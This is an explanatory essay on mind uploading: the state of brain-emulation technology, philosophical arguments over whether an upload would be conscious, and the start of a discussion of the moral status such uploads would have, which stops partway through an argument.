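# Uploaded minds: what they would be owed, whether to upload, and the case for going slowly

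## What uploading is and which decisions it forces

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for moving a mind from a brain to a computer. Technicians would scan the brain of a particular person or animal in fine detail, build a computer model of that brain, and run the model. The model is called a *whole brain emulation*, and the mind that runs on it, if there is one, is called the *upload*. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and the most complex nervous system that researchers have simulated from a wiring diagram is a fruit fly's.

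The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in *Mind Children* (1988), where he imagined software taking over from a conscious brain one neuron at a time. After a 2007 workshop at Oxford, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out an engineering roadmap, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) measured the field against it. Both reports are technical and mostly don't address the ethics.

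### From a brain to a running model

A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would contain the stored trace of the memory, or would lack it if the diarist had forgotten.

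Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a system has an internal state $x$ that changes by the rule $x(t+1)=f(I,x(t))$, where $I$ is the input, and that it produces the output $O(t)=g(x(t))$. A second system, with state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if $F=f$, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so no model could track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest settling for a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's noise, so that it behaves as the original might have.

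*Fidelity* is how closely an emulation matches the brain it models, and lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of it. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill et al., 2026) describes a virtual fly that walked realistically with a worm's wiring diagram in place of a fly's.

**Scan.** Scanning currently begins with a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph every section under an electron microscope. Participants at the Oxford workshop agreed that a scan would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less. The images must show every neuron and every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Together these give the *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which.

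The scan must also capture some chemistry, such as which transmitter a synapse uses and which ion channels sit in a neuron's membrane. Electron microscopes show little of this. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, shows more by swelling the tissue and labelling its proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues also want recordings of the brain's activity, made while the person is alive, because wiring alone does not determine how readily each neuron fires. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time, and in large brains the coverage will probably stay low for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer much of its function from its structure, which is an unsolved problem.

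**Model.** Software lines up the images, traces each neuron through them, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates quantities such as the strength of each connection. Human proofreaders correct the errors. Modellers then write equations for how each part changes from moment to moment, including how synapses strengthen and weaken with use, which an upload would need in order to learn.

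Even a small brain is hard to emulate. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Current models reproduce some of its behaviours, but the doctoral student Davy Deng points out that nobody has successfully emulated its brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. Deng was speaking in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a set of interviews with neuroscientists at MIT.

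Sandberg and Bostrom think modellers could emulate a brain without understanding all of it. If they have the parts and the local rules by which the parts affect each other, the behaviour of the whole should follow. They might therefore build a working emulation without knowing how it produces intelligence or consciousness, so technical success would do little to answer the hardest philosophical question.

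The approach depends on scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the fine workings of a system stop affecting the larger ones. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following each atom, but turbulent fluids lack this separation. If brains lack it too, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

**Run.** The computer must hold the model and move signals around inside it quickly enough. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale model would need one to three petabytes of memory, thousands of times what a leading graphics chip held that year (*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website summarising their report). The upload also needs a virtual or robotic body that turns its motor signals into movement and sends sensations back, and surroundings for that body to act in. Holden Karnofsky guesses in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* that a setting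 that allows talking, reading and typing might be enough.

A big enough computer can't produce an upload without a good scan. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of natural speed. According to Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, they had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons that drew on reference databases, so it models mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex of a particular mouse.

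### Three routes

The procedure just described is called *destructive uploading* because the scan destroys the original brain. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) reports a widespread view that this may be the first form of uploading to become feasible. Connectome researchers already scan animal brains this way.

A *non-destructive* scan would leave the brain alive and intact. No existing instrument is close to being able to do this. Living brain tissue moves, and in cats the pulse alone shifts it by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres. X-rays strong enough would injure the patient, and the drift of water molecules limits MRI to a resolution of a few thousandths of a millimetre, which is hundreds of times too coarse. The remaining proposals include swarms of microscopic machines that would settle in the brain and record from inside. Sandberg and Bostrom could not say whether those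 would work.

In *gradual replacement*, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, and takes its place. The process repeats until no biological neurons remain. This is harder to engineer than slicing, because the devices must read a living, changing brain and interact with it at the same time. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that this method will be developed first.

The method of uploading determines who exists afterwards. A destructive scan leaves only the upload. A non-destructive scan leaves both the original person and the upload, who can each claim the same life. This is a case of *branching*, in which one person has two or more simultaneous continuers. Gradual replacement leaves a single being who may never have noticed a break.

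### The state of the technology in late 2026

Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm and the fruit fly. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents the newest as a seamless map of one male fly's brain and nerve cord. It appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026 and contains over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. Mammals are far behind. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and the largest in a human covers a similar volume of a brain some three thousand times bigger. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect a full mouse map in another 10 to 15 years. A co-author of the 2025 survey, writing for Asimov Press, thinks recent methods could produce one in about five years for $100 million,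 whereas the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that it would take up to 17 years. Even a full map would not yet be an emulation. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, puts a human emulation a few decades away, even though the institute does neuroscience research and contributed to the 2025 survey.

### Consciousness and moral status

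Sandberg and Bostrom list separate standards of success for an emulation of a person. It could act and remember as that person does, it could have experiences, and it could be the same person or a continuation of that person. If the engineering works, an emulation might act and remember well enough to satisfy the patient's own family and still leave open whether it has experiences and whether it is the patient or a continuation of the patient.

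A being is *conscious* if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. When a person touches a hot stove and their hand jerks back, the pain they feel is the conscious part of the reaction.

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, and so can be wronged. Somebody who smashes a laptop wrongs its owner, not the laptop. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a digital person who puts a hand on a virtual stove, cries out and pulls away. If the burn is bad for that person, and this is a reason to prevent it whatever anyone else wants, then the person has moral status.

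Whether anything hurts in that case depends on what consciousness requires. According to *functionalism*, consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. According to the *biological view*, it requires living tissue, or physical properties that a digital computer lacks. Chalmers, who leans towards functionalism, points out that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of organisation, but a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Functionalists expect consciousness to be like computing, while defenders of the biological view expect it to be like wetness. Even if functionalism is true, an emulation that gets the organisation wrong might not be conscious, so fidelity matters morally as well as technically.

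### Two meanings of "gradual"

People who recommend going gradually may mean *gradual replacement*, in which artificial parts replace one brain's neurons a few at a time. They may instead mean *staged adoption*, in which a society allows uploading in steps, with a review before each one.

Staged adoption and gradual replacement can each happen without the other. A country could permit destructive uploading for ten dying volunteers, then study the results for some years before deciding whether to allow an eleventh. Adoption would be staged, but the volunteers' uploads would not be gradual. Another country could offer gradual replacement to every adult on the first day.

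The arguments for gradual replacement and staged adoption also address different questions. The main argument for gradual replacement is that if every new part does exactly what the old part did, there is no plausible point at which consciousness would end. Even if that is right, it doesn't help a government decide how many people to admit in the first year. Staged adoption appeals because a society can stop when something goes wrong, but a patient still wouldn't know whether he will survive the scan.

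Chalmers predicts that replacing parts of individual brains would also change what a whole society believes. Once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, he expects that few will seriously believe those friends and relatives lack consciousness. But this belief wouldn't show that consciousness had survived, because the artificial parts would be designed to produce normal behaviour either way. Chalmers himself grants that the loss of consciousness would remain a logical possibility.

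### Who has to decide, and when

Researchers will face the first decisions, long before anyone scans a human being to upload them. The roadmap starts with worms and moves through insects, mice and larger mammals before it reaches people, and some emulated animal along the way may be able to suffer. Its makers will have to judge whether it is conscious and what they would owe it if it were. There is no accepted test for consciousness, and Caitlin Lienkaemper, another of the McGovern Institute researchers, says that no theory of consciousness is yet complete enough to give reason to trust any measurement. Researchers will therefore also need a policy to follow until a test exists. They can settle which experiments to run, and on which animals, only after they have dealt with these questions.

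The patient must then decide whether to upload. Chalmers divides this decision into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person as the patient, and he says he would hesitate before a destructive scan himself. The patient must also consider that the product might be botched or fraudulent. Jeffrey Brown, who works on brain mapping at MIT, worries about people giving up their health or agency for a digital model that is not really them.

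Before the first human scan, legislators would have to decide whether an upload is a person or property, and who may copy it, alter its surroundings or switch it off. They cannot wait for that patient to make up his mind, because whoever owned the computer would control whether the upload continued to exist.

The public has to decide whether to allow uploading at all. This decision also belongs to people who would never upload, because uploads can be copied, and Karnofsky expects uploads to quickly become most of the population and hold most of the power. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, thinks that nobody can stop people from pursuing an idea once they have it, but hopes that they can build guardrails. If she is right, the public can still choose whether to open uploading to everyone at once or in stages. To choose, it would have to judge whether the early stages would teach a society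 anything it could not have worked out beforehand.

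## Judging whether an upload would be conscious

There is no accepted test for consciousness, so we can only judge by argument whether an upload would be conscious. Most of the arguments concern an idealised upload that reproduces everything in the brain that affects what the brain does. Functionalists and biological theorists disagree about whether even this upload would be conscious.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

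Much of the debate concerns a thought experiment in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers's thesis is that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system has the same qualia. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the input, but not what the parts are made of. The description has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description probably is. He offers the thesis as a law of nature and grants that exceptions are conceivable.

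Suppose surgeons carry out a gradual replacement with silicon chips, each of which turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the neuron it replaces. Chalmers gives the name Robot to the patient whose neurons are all chips. In steps, the argument that Robot is conscious goes like this:

1. Surgeons could exchange each neuron for an artificial part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have.
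2. If they did, the patient would go on saying, doing and judging whatever he would have otherwise.
3. If Robot has no experiences, the patient's experience either vanished at a single swap or faded over many.
4. It did not vanish at a single swap.
5. It did not fade.

So Robot is conscious. To reach an upload, the argument needs one more premise:

6. A computer running an emulation of the brain shares whatever made Robot conscious.

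If premise 4 were false, a single neuron could make the difference between a full conscious life and none. Surgeons could turn a person's experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law contains a jump like that. Experience turning on and off may not in itself be as absurd as it sounds. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, cites evidence that ordinary experience may come in separate frames, with gaps that people don't notice because they experience nothing during them. But that doesn't explain why one neuron should matter so much, and few critics attack the argument at this premise.

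Premise 5 is much more contested. Chalmers imagines a patient, Joe, who is halfway through the swaps. Joe is at a basketball game, exclaiming at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complaining of a headache. If his experience is fading, he actually sees a tepid pink and feels only the mildest twinge. He would then be wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, with no way to find out, even though he reasons as well as ever. People's experience also fades when they fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, whereas Joe can still tell apart every shade he could before.

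The philosopher John Searle imagined a more frightening version, in which the patient does notice. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could hold this new belief. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and Searle presumably doesn't think the chips have the belief by themselves. Unless beliefs can exist independently of everything going on in the brain, a patient whose experience is fading doesn't know it.

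Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, which suggests that someone could be that wrong about his own experience. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is damaged and Joe's is not. Ned Block, a philosopher who defends a biological theory of consciousness, says this reply begs the question, because Joe counts as undamaged only if function is all that matters. If it isn't, on his view, the process by which Joe inspects his experience is failing badly. Mogensen thinks Block is right that the argument needs firmer support here, although he wouldn't be surprised if somebody found it. A sceptic who needs this argument also already distrusts Robot's claim to be conscious, so he needs some special reason to trust Joe, who is half Robot. Premise 5 generalises from people whose judgements about their experience are mostly sound, and none of those people had chips in place of neurons.

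Mogensen's own objection is that Joe might be neither conscious nor unconscious. Suppose that seeing the game just is a certain pattern of activity across the brain, as water just is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, and in the middle of the series there is no fact about whether it is. There is then no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely doesn't have a murky one, so he is never definitely mistaken. Nor could one truly say of any particular swap that experience was present before it and absent after. This avoids both premise 4 and premise 5, but its defender has to accept that there may be no fact about whether somebody is having any experience at all, and that conscious activity is brain-wide, which some neuroscientists dispute. Mogensen doesn't conclude that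 Robot is unconscious, only that Chalmers hasn't ruled it out.

A companion argument concerns what Robot's experience is like. Suppose Robot sees blue where the patient sees red. If the replacement is divided into ten equal steps, at least one step must make a noticeable difference, because red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. Suppose the chips for that step are installed beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the patient's experience alternate between two colours, yet he would notice nothing, because everything he thinks and says stays the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading experience.

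Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disagrees. He sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss a real change if the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front stayed exactly the same. Chalmers's answer is that everyone's qualia may then be dancing all the time, since the molecules in a brain change constantly. But a biological theorist can say that only living neurons produce the experience of red, and that a neuron with new molecules is still a living neuron. Mogensen notes that Chalmers has since come to regard the fading qualia argument as the stronger of his two.

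### Parts that do everything a neuron does

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, denies premise 1. He thinks the replacement stories date from a time when people thought of neurons as switches. A neuron also takes part in the diffusion of small molecules through the brain, responds to blood flow, and changes as events inside it regulate its genes. Pober and Schwitzgebel add, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), that the length of the fibres affects when signals arrive, and that small differences in timing can have large effects. They also point out that nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and acts on what is inside. A part that copied all of this would probably have to be another biological neuron.

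On this account, the patient would behave more and more oddly as the swaps went on, so there would be no puzzle about how experience could fade without any outward sign. Godfrey-Smith's view is *fine-grained functionalism*, which holds that consciousness depends on what the parts do, not on a special ingredient in living tissue. But the parts, he argues, do far more than a wiring diagram shows, and silicon parts would do different things.

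Chalmers replies that engineering difficulties don't refute the principle, because gradual replacement must work between some pairs of systems. He adds that if silicon cannot match a neuron, no silicon duplicate exists that could be a counterexample. Both replies defend the principle, but neither helps a patient judge whether a particular machine would be conscious.

A lower standard would help him more. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation's errors stay below the brain's own noise. If the chips met that standard, Joe would differ from his unaltered self no more than he might have through noise alone, and premise 5 would matter again. Whether silicon parts inside a living brain could meet it is an empirical question, and the list above gives reason to doubt that they could.

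An upload doesn't need such parts, however. *Digital people*, an essay on Karnofsky's argument, points out that simulating a brain differs from replacing pieces of one. A chip in a living brain must absorb real nitric oxide and release real transmitters, whereas a program only has to calculate their effects on simulated cells. It can model chemistry, blood and supporting cells in as much detail as turns out to matter. Bostrom describes an extreme case, which he calls unrealistic, where the program would apply quantum mechanics to every particle. Godfrey-Smith himself accepts that a system built from scratch might simulate the brain's activities.

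This defends the upload but rules out the replacement argument. If no series of working half-silicon patients connects the brain to the program, nobody can ask where in the series experience faded. The essay concedes this and relies instead on a different argument from Karnofsky.

### The same grounds for belief

In his Cold Takes FAQ, Karnofsky imagines talking to a detailed digital copy of himself. He explains to the copy that it is a simulation, and it goes on insisting that it is conscious, just as he would if someone showed him that he was one. Written out, the argument is:

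1. The copy reasons exactly as its original does and has the same facts to go on.
2. On that basis it concludes that it is conscious.
3. The original reaches the same conclusion about himself, and he is justified.
4. If two reasoners have the same grounds for a belief, nobody can reasonably accept it from one and reject it from the other.

So nobody can reasonably deny that the copy is conscious.

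The weak point is the phrase "the same facts" in the first premise. When Karnofsky burns his hand, his evidence that he is in pain seems to include the pain itself. If the copy feels nothing, it lacks that evidence, though it will describe it in the same words. Claiming that the original and the copy have the same evidence therefore assumes that the copy has experiences, which the argument was meant to establish.

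Karnofsky also thinks that whatever consciousness is, it must be what causes people to say they are conscious. A neuron's material contributes to that statement only through the signals the neuron sends. The copy processes the same signals and makes the same statement, so whatever causes the statement in a human being is present in the copy too. A biological theorist can reply that one effect may have two different causes, just as a thermometer and a recording of a thermometer can show the same reading. The theorist must then explain why the copy would describe consciousness so exactly without ever having had it. The usual explanation is that the copy's builders took its structure from a conscious brain.

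*Digital people* concludes that this argument succeeds where the fading qualia argument failed, provided the copy is functionally equivalent to its original in every respect. That seems too generous, because the argument shows only that the copy would not be unreasonable to believe it is conscious, and that belief could still be false. Karnofsky himself says that if digital people could not be conscious, they would still believe that they were.

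### Whether running a model is enough

Critics of uploading often argue that a simulated brain feels no pain, just as a simulated volcano buries no towns. They use this comparison to challenge premise 6 of the replacement argument, which is that a running emulation shares whatever made the brain of chips conscious.

The volcano example, like Chalmers's simulated rainstorm, persuades only people who already think that consciousness is unlike computing. But most simulations lack the properties of what they simulate, so functionalists need a reason to think that a simulation of consciousness would be an exception.

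In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass Chinese questions under the door. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept. He understands none of the Chinese. Since a computer running the same program does nothing that he doesn't do, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His argument was about understanding, but people also use it to argue that uploads would not be conscious.

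The standard reply is that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he would still understand no Chinese. But a person who carried out billions of steps by heart might be running a second mind without knowing it, so the man's failure to understand Chinese is only weak evidence that nothing in the system understands it. Searle also considered a program that copies a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron, which is closer to an upload. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, one for each connection in the brain, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything.

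Chalmers replies that it would seem just as obvious that a hundred billion cells in a skull could not be conscious, if people did not know otherwise. He also describes how a brain could gradually be turned into the Chinese Room. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. These people then double up, each taking over a colleague's tasks and keeping written records, until only one remains, working through an enormous pile of paper. If the causal organisation survives every merger, the worry about fading arises at each step, as it did for Joe. Someone who thinks the room is not conscious must say that experience faded away during the mergers while every answer stayed the same.

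*Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, implies just that. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole. Theorists measure this by finding the division of the system that makes the least difference to it and calculating how large that difference is. The result is called phi (Φ). If the system can be divided in a way that makes no difference to it, its Φ is zero and, according to the theory, it is not conscious.

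According to the theory, consciousness depends on the hardware. In a brain, huge numbers of neurons act on one another at the same time. In an ordinary computer, each transistor affects only a few others at each clock tick, and the circuits are the same whatever program the machine runs. A program emulating a brain describes the neurons' many interactions, but the transistors don't interact that way themselves. Defenders of the theory therefore say that an emulation on an ordinary computer would have little or no consciousness, however faithful it was. They could accept that a machine was conscious if its physical parts were connected as neurons are.

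That makes Robot different from an upload in a way Karnofsky doesn't address. At the end of his own replacement story, he removes the connected digital neurons from the head and calls the result a simulation running on a computer. But a box holding 86 billion linked devices, one per neuron, might score well on the theory's measure, while a program that calculates the same neurons in turn on a few thousand processors would not.

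The best reply to integrated information theory is Chalmers's doubling-up story. If the theory were right, the patient's experience would shrink or stop as engineers moved the work of more chips onto shared processors, yet he would report no change. A theorist who accepts that outcome must give up the link between experience and rational judgement that supports premise 5. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also showed that a large enough grid of very simple logic gates, doing nothing anyone would call intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, but many people would sooner give up the theory.

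### What living tissue might contribute

Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* (2022) argues for a biological theory of consciousness, after first surveying its rivals. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the mind has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. Neither theory requires neurons, so an emulation could satisfy either. On the biological theory, consciousness comes from the way nerve cells pass information between electrical and chemical forms, so an emulation can't be conscious.

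One of Block's arguments for the biological theory uses a 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling, who flashed three rows of four letters at his subjects. When he asked for all the letters, they could name three or four. But when he cued one row just after the letters vanished, they could name three or four from that row, whichever it was. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve letters but could access only a few. If he is right, people can be conscious of more than they can access, and theories that explain consciousness by access are wrong.

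Other researchers interpret the experiment differently. Even on Block's reading, it counts only against theories that tie consciousness to access. A functionalist could instead tie consciousness to the detailed visual processing that comes earlier, which a good emulation would also reproduce. The experiment may count more strongly against premise 5. If people regularly experience more than they can report, it is slightly less incredible that a patient could misjudge his experience, though Joe's error would be far larger than anything Sperling found.

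Mandelbaum puts more weight on brain chemistry. Serotonin, dopamine and many other *neuromodulators* change how neurons behave without altering the wiring. They can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm, and in the roundworm they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs that work on them can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations while the wiring stays the same. A copy of the wiring alone would therefore leave out chemistry that matters to a mind.

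This is convincing, but it applies only to emulations that copy just the wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues already ask for molecular detail. Mandelbaum anticipates this reply and says it leaves a choice between the biological theory and what he calls subneural functionalism, the view that the organisation that matters lies below the level of whole neurons. On the second view, conscious uploads would still be possible in principle but much harder to build, and perhaps unbuildable if every molecule matters. He doesn't claim that the biological theory is true, and calls it "extremely underspecified".

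Johannes Jaeger, a biologist, is far less cautious in Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026), which he also published as *The Cyborg Myth*. He puts the chance that uploading will ever happen and make people immortal at "basically zero". He says the replacement argument treats a brain like the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every plank and still had a working ship. But a plank has one fixed job, while a cell keeps rebuilding itself. Its metabolism makes proteins, which fold only in the right chemical surroundings. The cell's membrane maintains those surroundings with the help of other proteins. Each process depends on the rest, so what the cell can do keeps changing from within, and nobody can list its functions in advance. A program cannot rebuild the chips it runs on. Jaeger concludes that simulations will never capture everything a living system might do, and that computers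 of the present design cannot be sentient.

Jaeger is right that surgeons could never be certain a chip had captured everything relevant about a neuron. But an upload only has to behave as the original brain plausibly would have, not capture everything that brain might ever do. The larger gap is at the end of his argument, because even if life depends on cells that build themselves, he would need another argument to show that experiences such as seeing red do too. He says that computers cannot support sentience "as we define these concepts in the living world", which comes close to settling the question by definition.

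The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini made a more measured case under the same title five years earlier. *The Myth of Mind Uploading* (2021) separates the assumption that engineers can build realistic simulations of human brains from the assumption that those simulations would have conscious minds like the originals. He finds both implausible. (He also thinks it false that a person would survive as the simulation, which is a separate matter.)

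Another reply applies to biological theories in general. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) distinguishes the claim that living matter is special in itself from the claim that it processes information in ways other matter cannot, and argues that only the second can have empirical support. If a silicon system and a brain processed everything in the same way and differed only in material, it is hard to see what observation could show that one of them felt nothing. This is a fair point, but it favours functionalism less than it may seem to, because no observation could show that the silicon system felt something, either.

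### The Copernican argument

An expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), lists among the reasons to expect digital minds that it would be implausibly parochial to think only non-digital materials can support experience. Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel have turned a related thought into an argument, in the draft paper that supplied some of the objections to silicon neurons above. They accept that those objections defeat the replacement argument, and they want a case for flexibility that doesn't rely on it. It has three premises:

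1. Over its lifetime the observable universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of substantially different materials are conscious.

Consciousness can exist in substantially different materials. A species is behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, regardless of what happens inside its members.

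The first premise requires only one such species per billion galaxies. In one survey of scientists, the median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. The paper supports the second premise with research into possible alien chemistry. Life built on silicon chains is almost certainly impossible, according to chemists it cites, but life in sulphuric acid, for instance, might keep carbon chains as its scaffold and use silicon widely in the groups attached to them.

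The third premise rests on the *Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, which Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) set out separately in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. Astronomers assume, until they learn otherwise, that the Earth is not at a privileged place in the universe. People should likewise assume that they are not privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings in being conscious. If only 2 per cent of such species had experiences, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. Schwitzgebel and Pober suppose that at least 20 per cent do, or at least 200 of the thousand species. It would then be odd if all of them happened to share our chemistry.

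Block would reject the third premise, because he thinks similarity to human beings is the only good reason to attribute consciousness to anything else. But many biological theorists could accept the whole argument. Jaeger allows that minds may be based on "utterly alien chemistries". He objects to computers because they don't build and maintain themselves, an objection that doesn't apply to an alien that lives in sulphuric acid.

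The argument also doesn't apply directly to uploads. Pober and Schwitzgebel grant that *humanlike* consciousness may need something very like human neurons, and an upload is supposed to have a humanlike mind. They also disagree with each other about computer chips. Pober would assume that today's chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we stop treating our own material as special, there is no good reason to exclude silicon, provided the system behaves in sophisticated enough ways. On his blog, Schwitzgebel (2026) calls the step from alien biology to chips a complicated and uncertain issue. The argument does rule out dismissing uploads simply because they aren't made of the same material as we are.

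### What each side has to deny

The table shows how the main views apply to a brain made of silicon chips, one for each neuron, and to an emulation of the same brain on an ordinary computer. The premise numbers refer to the replacement argument.

| View | Brain of chips | Emulation on an ordinary computer | What its defender must deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's functionalism | Conscious | Conscious | That a rational person could be wrong about nearly all his experience |
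| Fine-grained functionalism | Would not work like the original | Undecided; depends on whether simulating a process counts as carrying it out | Premise 1: silicon parts can match neurons |
| Integrated information theory | Possibly conscious | Little or no consciousness | Premise 6: the emulation shares what made the chips conscious |
| Biological theory | Not conscious | Not conscious | Premise 4 or 5, or that there is always a fact about whether Joe is conscious; or else premise 1 |

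Functionalists must therefore trust that a rule about rational people holds in a case unlike any that has occurred. Their opponents, if they grant that the parts could exist, must accept that people could lose their whole inner lives and go on talking as before. The opponents' position seems harder to believe, so functionalism has some advantage in the case of the brain made of chips. The advantage is smaller for software, because a sceptic can also deny premise 6. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the replacement argument fails at the outset.

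### The upload's own testimony

Why not ask the upload? Suppose an emulation is faithful, so that it says whatever its original would have said. The original, asked whether he was conscious, would have said yes. Let $T$ be the upload's saying yes and $C$ its being conscious. Then $T$ is certain whether or not $C$ is true, and Bayes's rule gives

$$\frac{P(C\mid T)}{P(\text{not }C\mid T)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(T\mid C)}{P(T\mid \text{not }C)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{1}{1}.$$

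If an upload says it is conscious, that doesn't change the probability that it is. Tears, poems and a detailed description of toothache don't change it either, if the original person would have produced the same.

Mandelbaum suggests that wanting something may involve feeling a certain way, in which case an upload without feelings would have no desires and would do nothing on its own. If he is right, an unconscious upload could not be a faithful copy, and an upload that kept asking its doctors for news of its family would be giving evidence of feeling. But this argument works only if a state without feeling could not play the role of a desire, and opponents of functionalism usually accept that one could.

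A *denial* would be informative. If an upload complained that colours had gone grey when the original person would not have, its makers would know that the emulation differed from the brain. They still wouldn't know whether the upload was reporting a faded experience or producing the words without having any experience.

Having the procedure oneself would not settle the question for anyone else. Jaeger challenges believers in the replacement argument to "do the swaps" and prove him wrong. Chalmers predicted in 1995 that a patient whose neurons were replaced with chips would report that nothing had changed, and would become more convinced than ever that consciousness depends on organisation. He thought this would be hard to dispute in practice but would not be proof. Putting the old neurons back wouldn't help, because the chips would have stored the same memories as the neurons would have.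 The restored patient would sincerely remember a vivid afternoon at a basketball game whether or not he had consciously experienced it.

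## Deciding what a conscious upload is owed

Suppose a conscious upload remembers the wedding of the person it was copied from, worries about his daughter, and wants the ache in its virtual back to stop. The people running the computer must decide whether they owe it everything they would owe a human patient, or something less.

### The same mind in a different material

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, propose a *principle of substrate non-discrimination*. A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as nerve cells or silicon. If two beings work in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in substrate, they have the same moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that rejecting this would be like racism, because a brain's material matters no more in itself than skin colour. The principle doesn't imply that a computer could be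 conscious, so someone who thinks consciousness requires biology can accept it and still hold that no program will ever meet its conditions.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky similarly propose that beings that differ only in how they came to exist have the same moral status. Most people already accept this about humans. Even opponents of cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby.

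An upload differs from its original in both material and origin, and each principle covers only one of these differences. The principles can be combined by supposing that engineers used the scan to grow a living duplicate of the brain. The duplicate would differ from the original only in origin and from the upload only in material, so all three would have the same status.

No real upload would work exactly as its original does, however, and neither principle tells us which departures matter. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, offer an argument that doesn't need an exact match:

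1. If one being deserves a degree of moral consideration that another doesn't, there must be some relevant difference between them that grounds this.
2. There are possible artificial intelligences that don't differ from human beings in any such respect.

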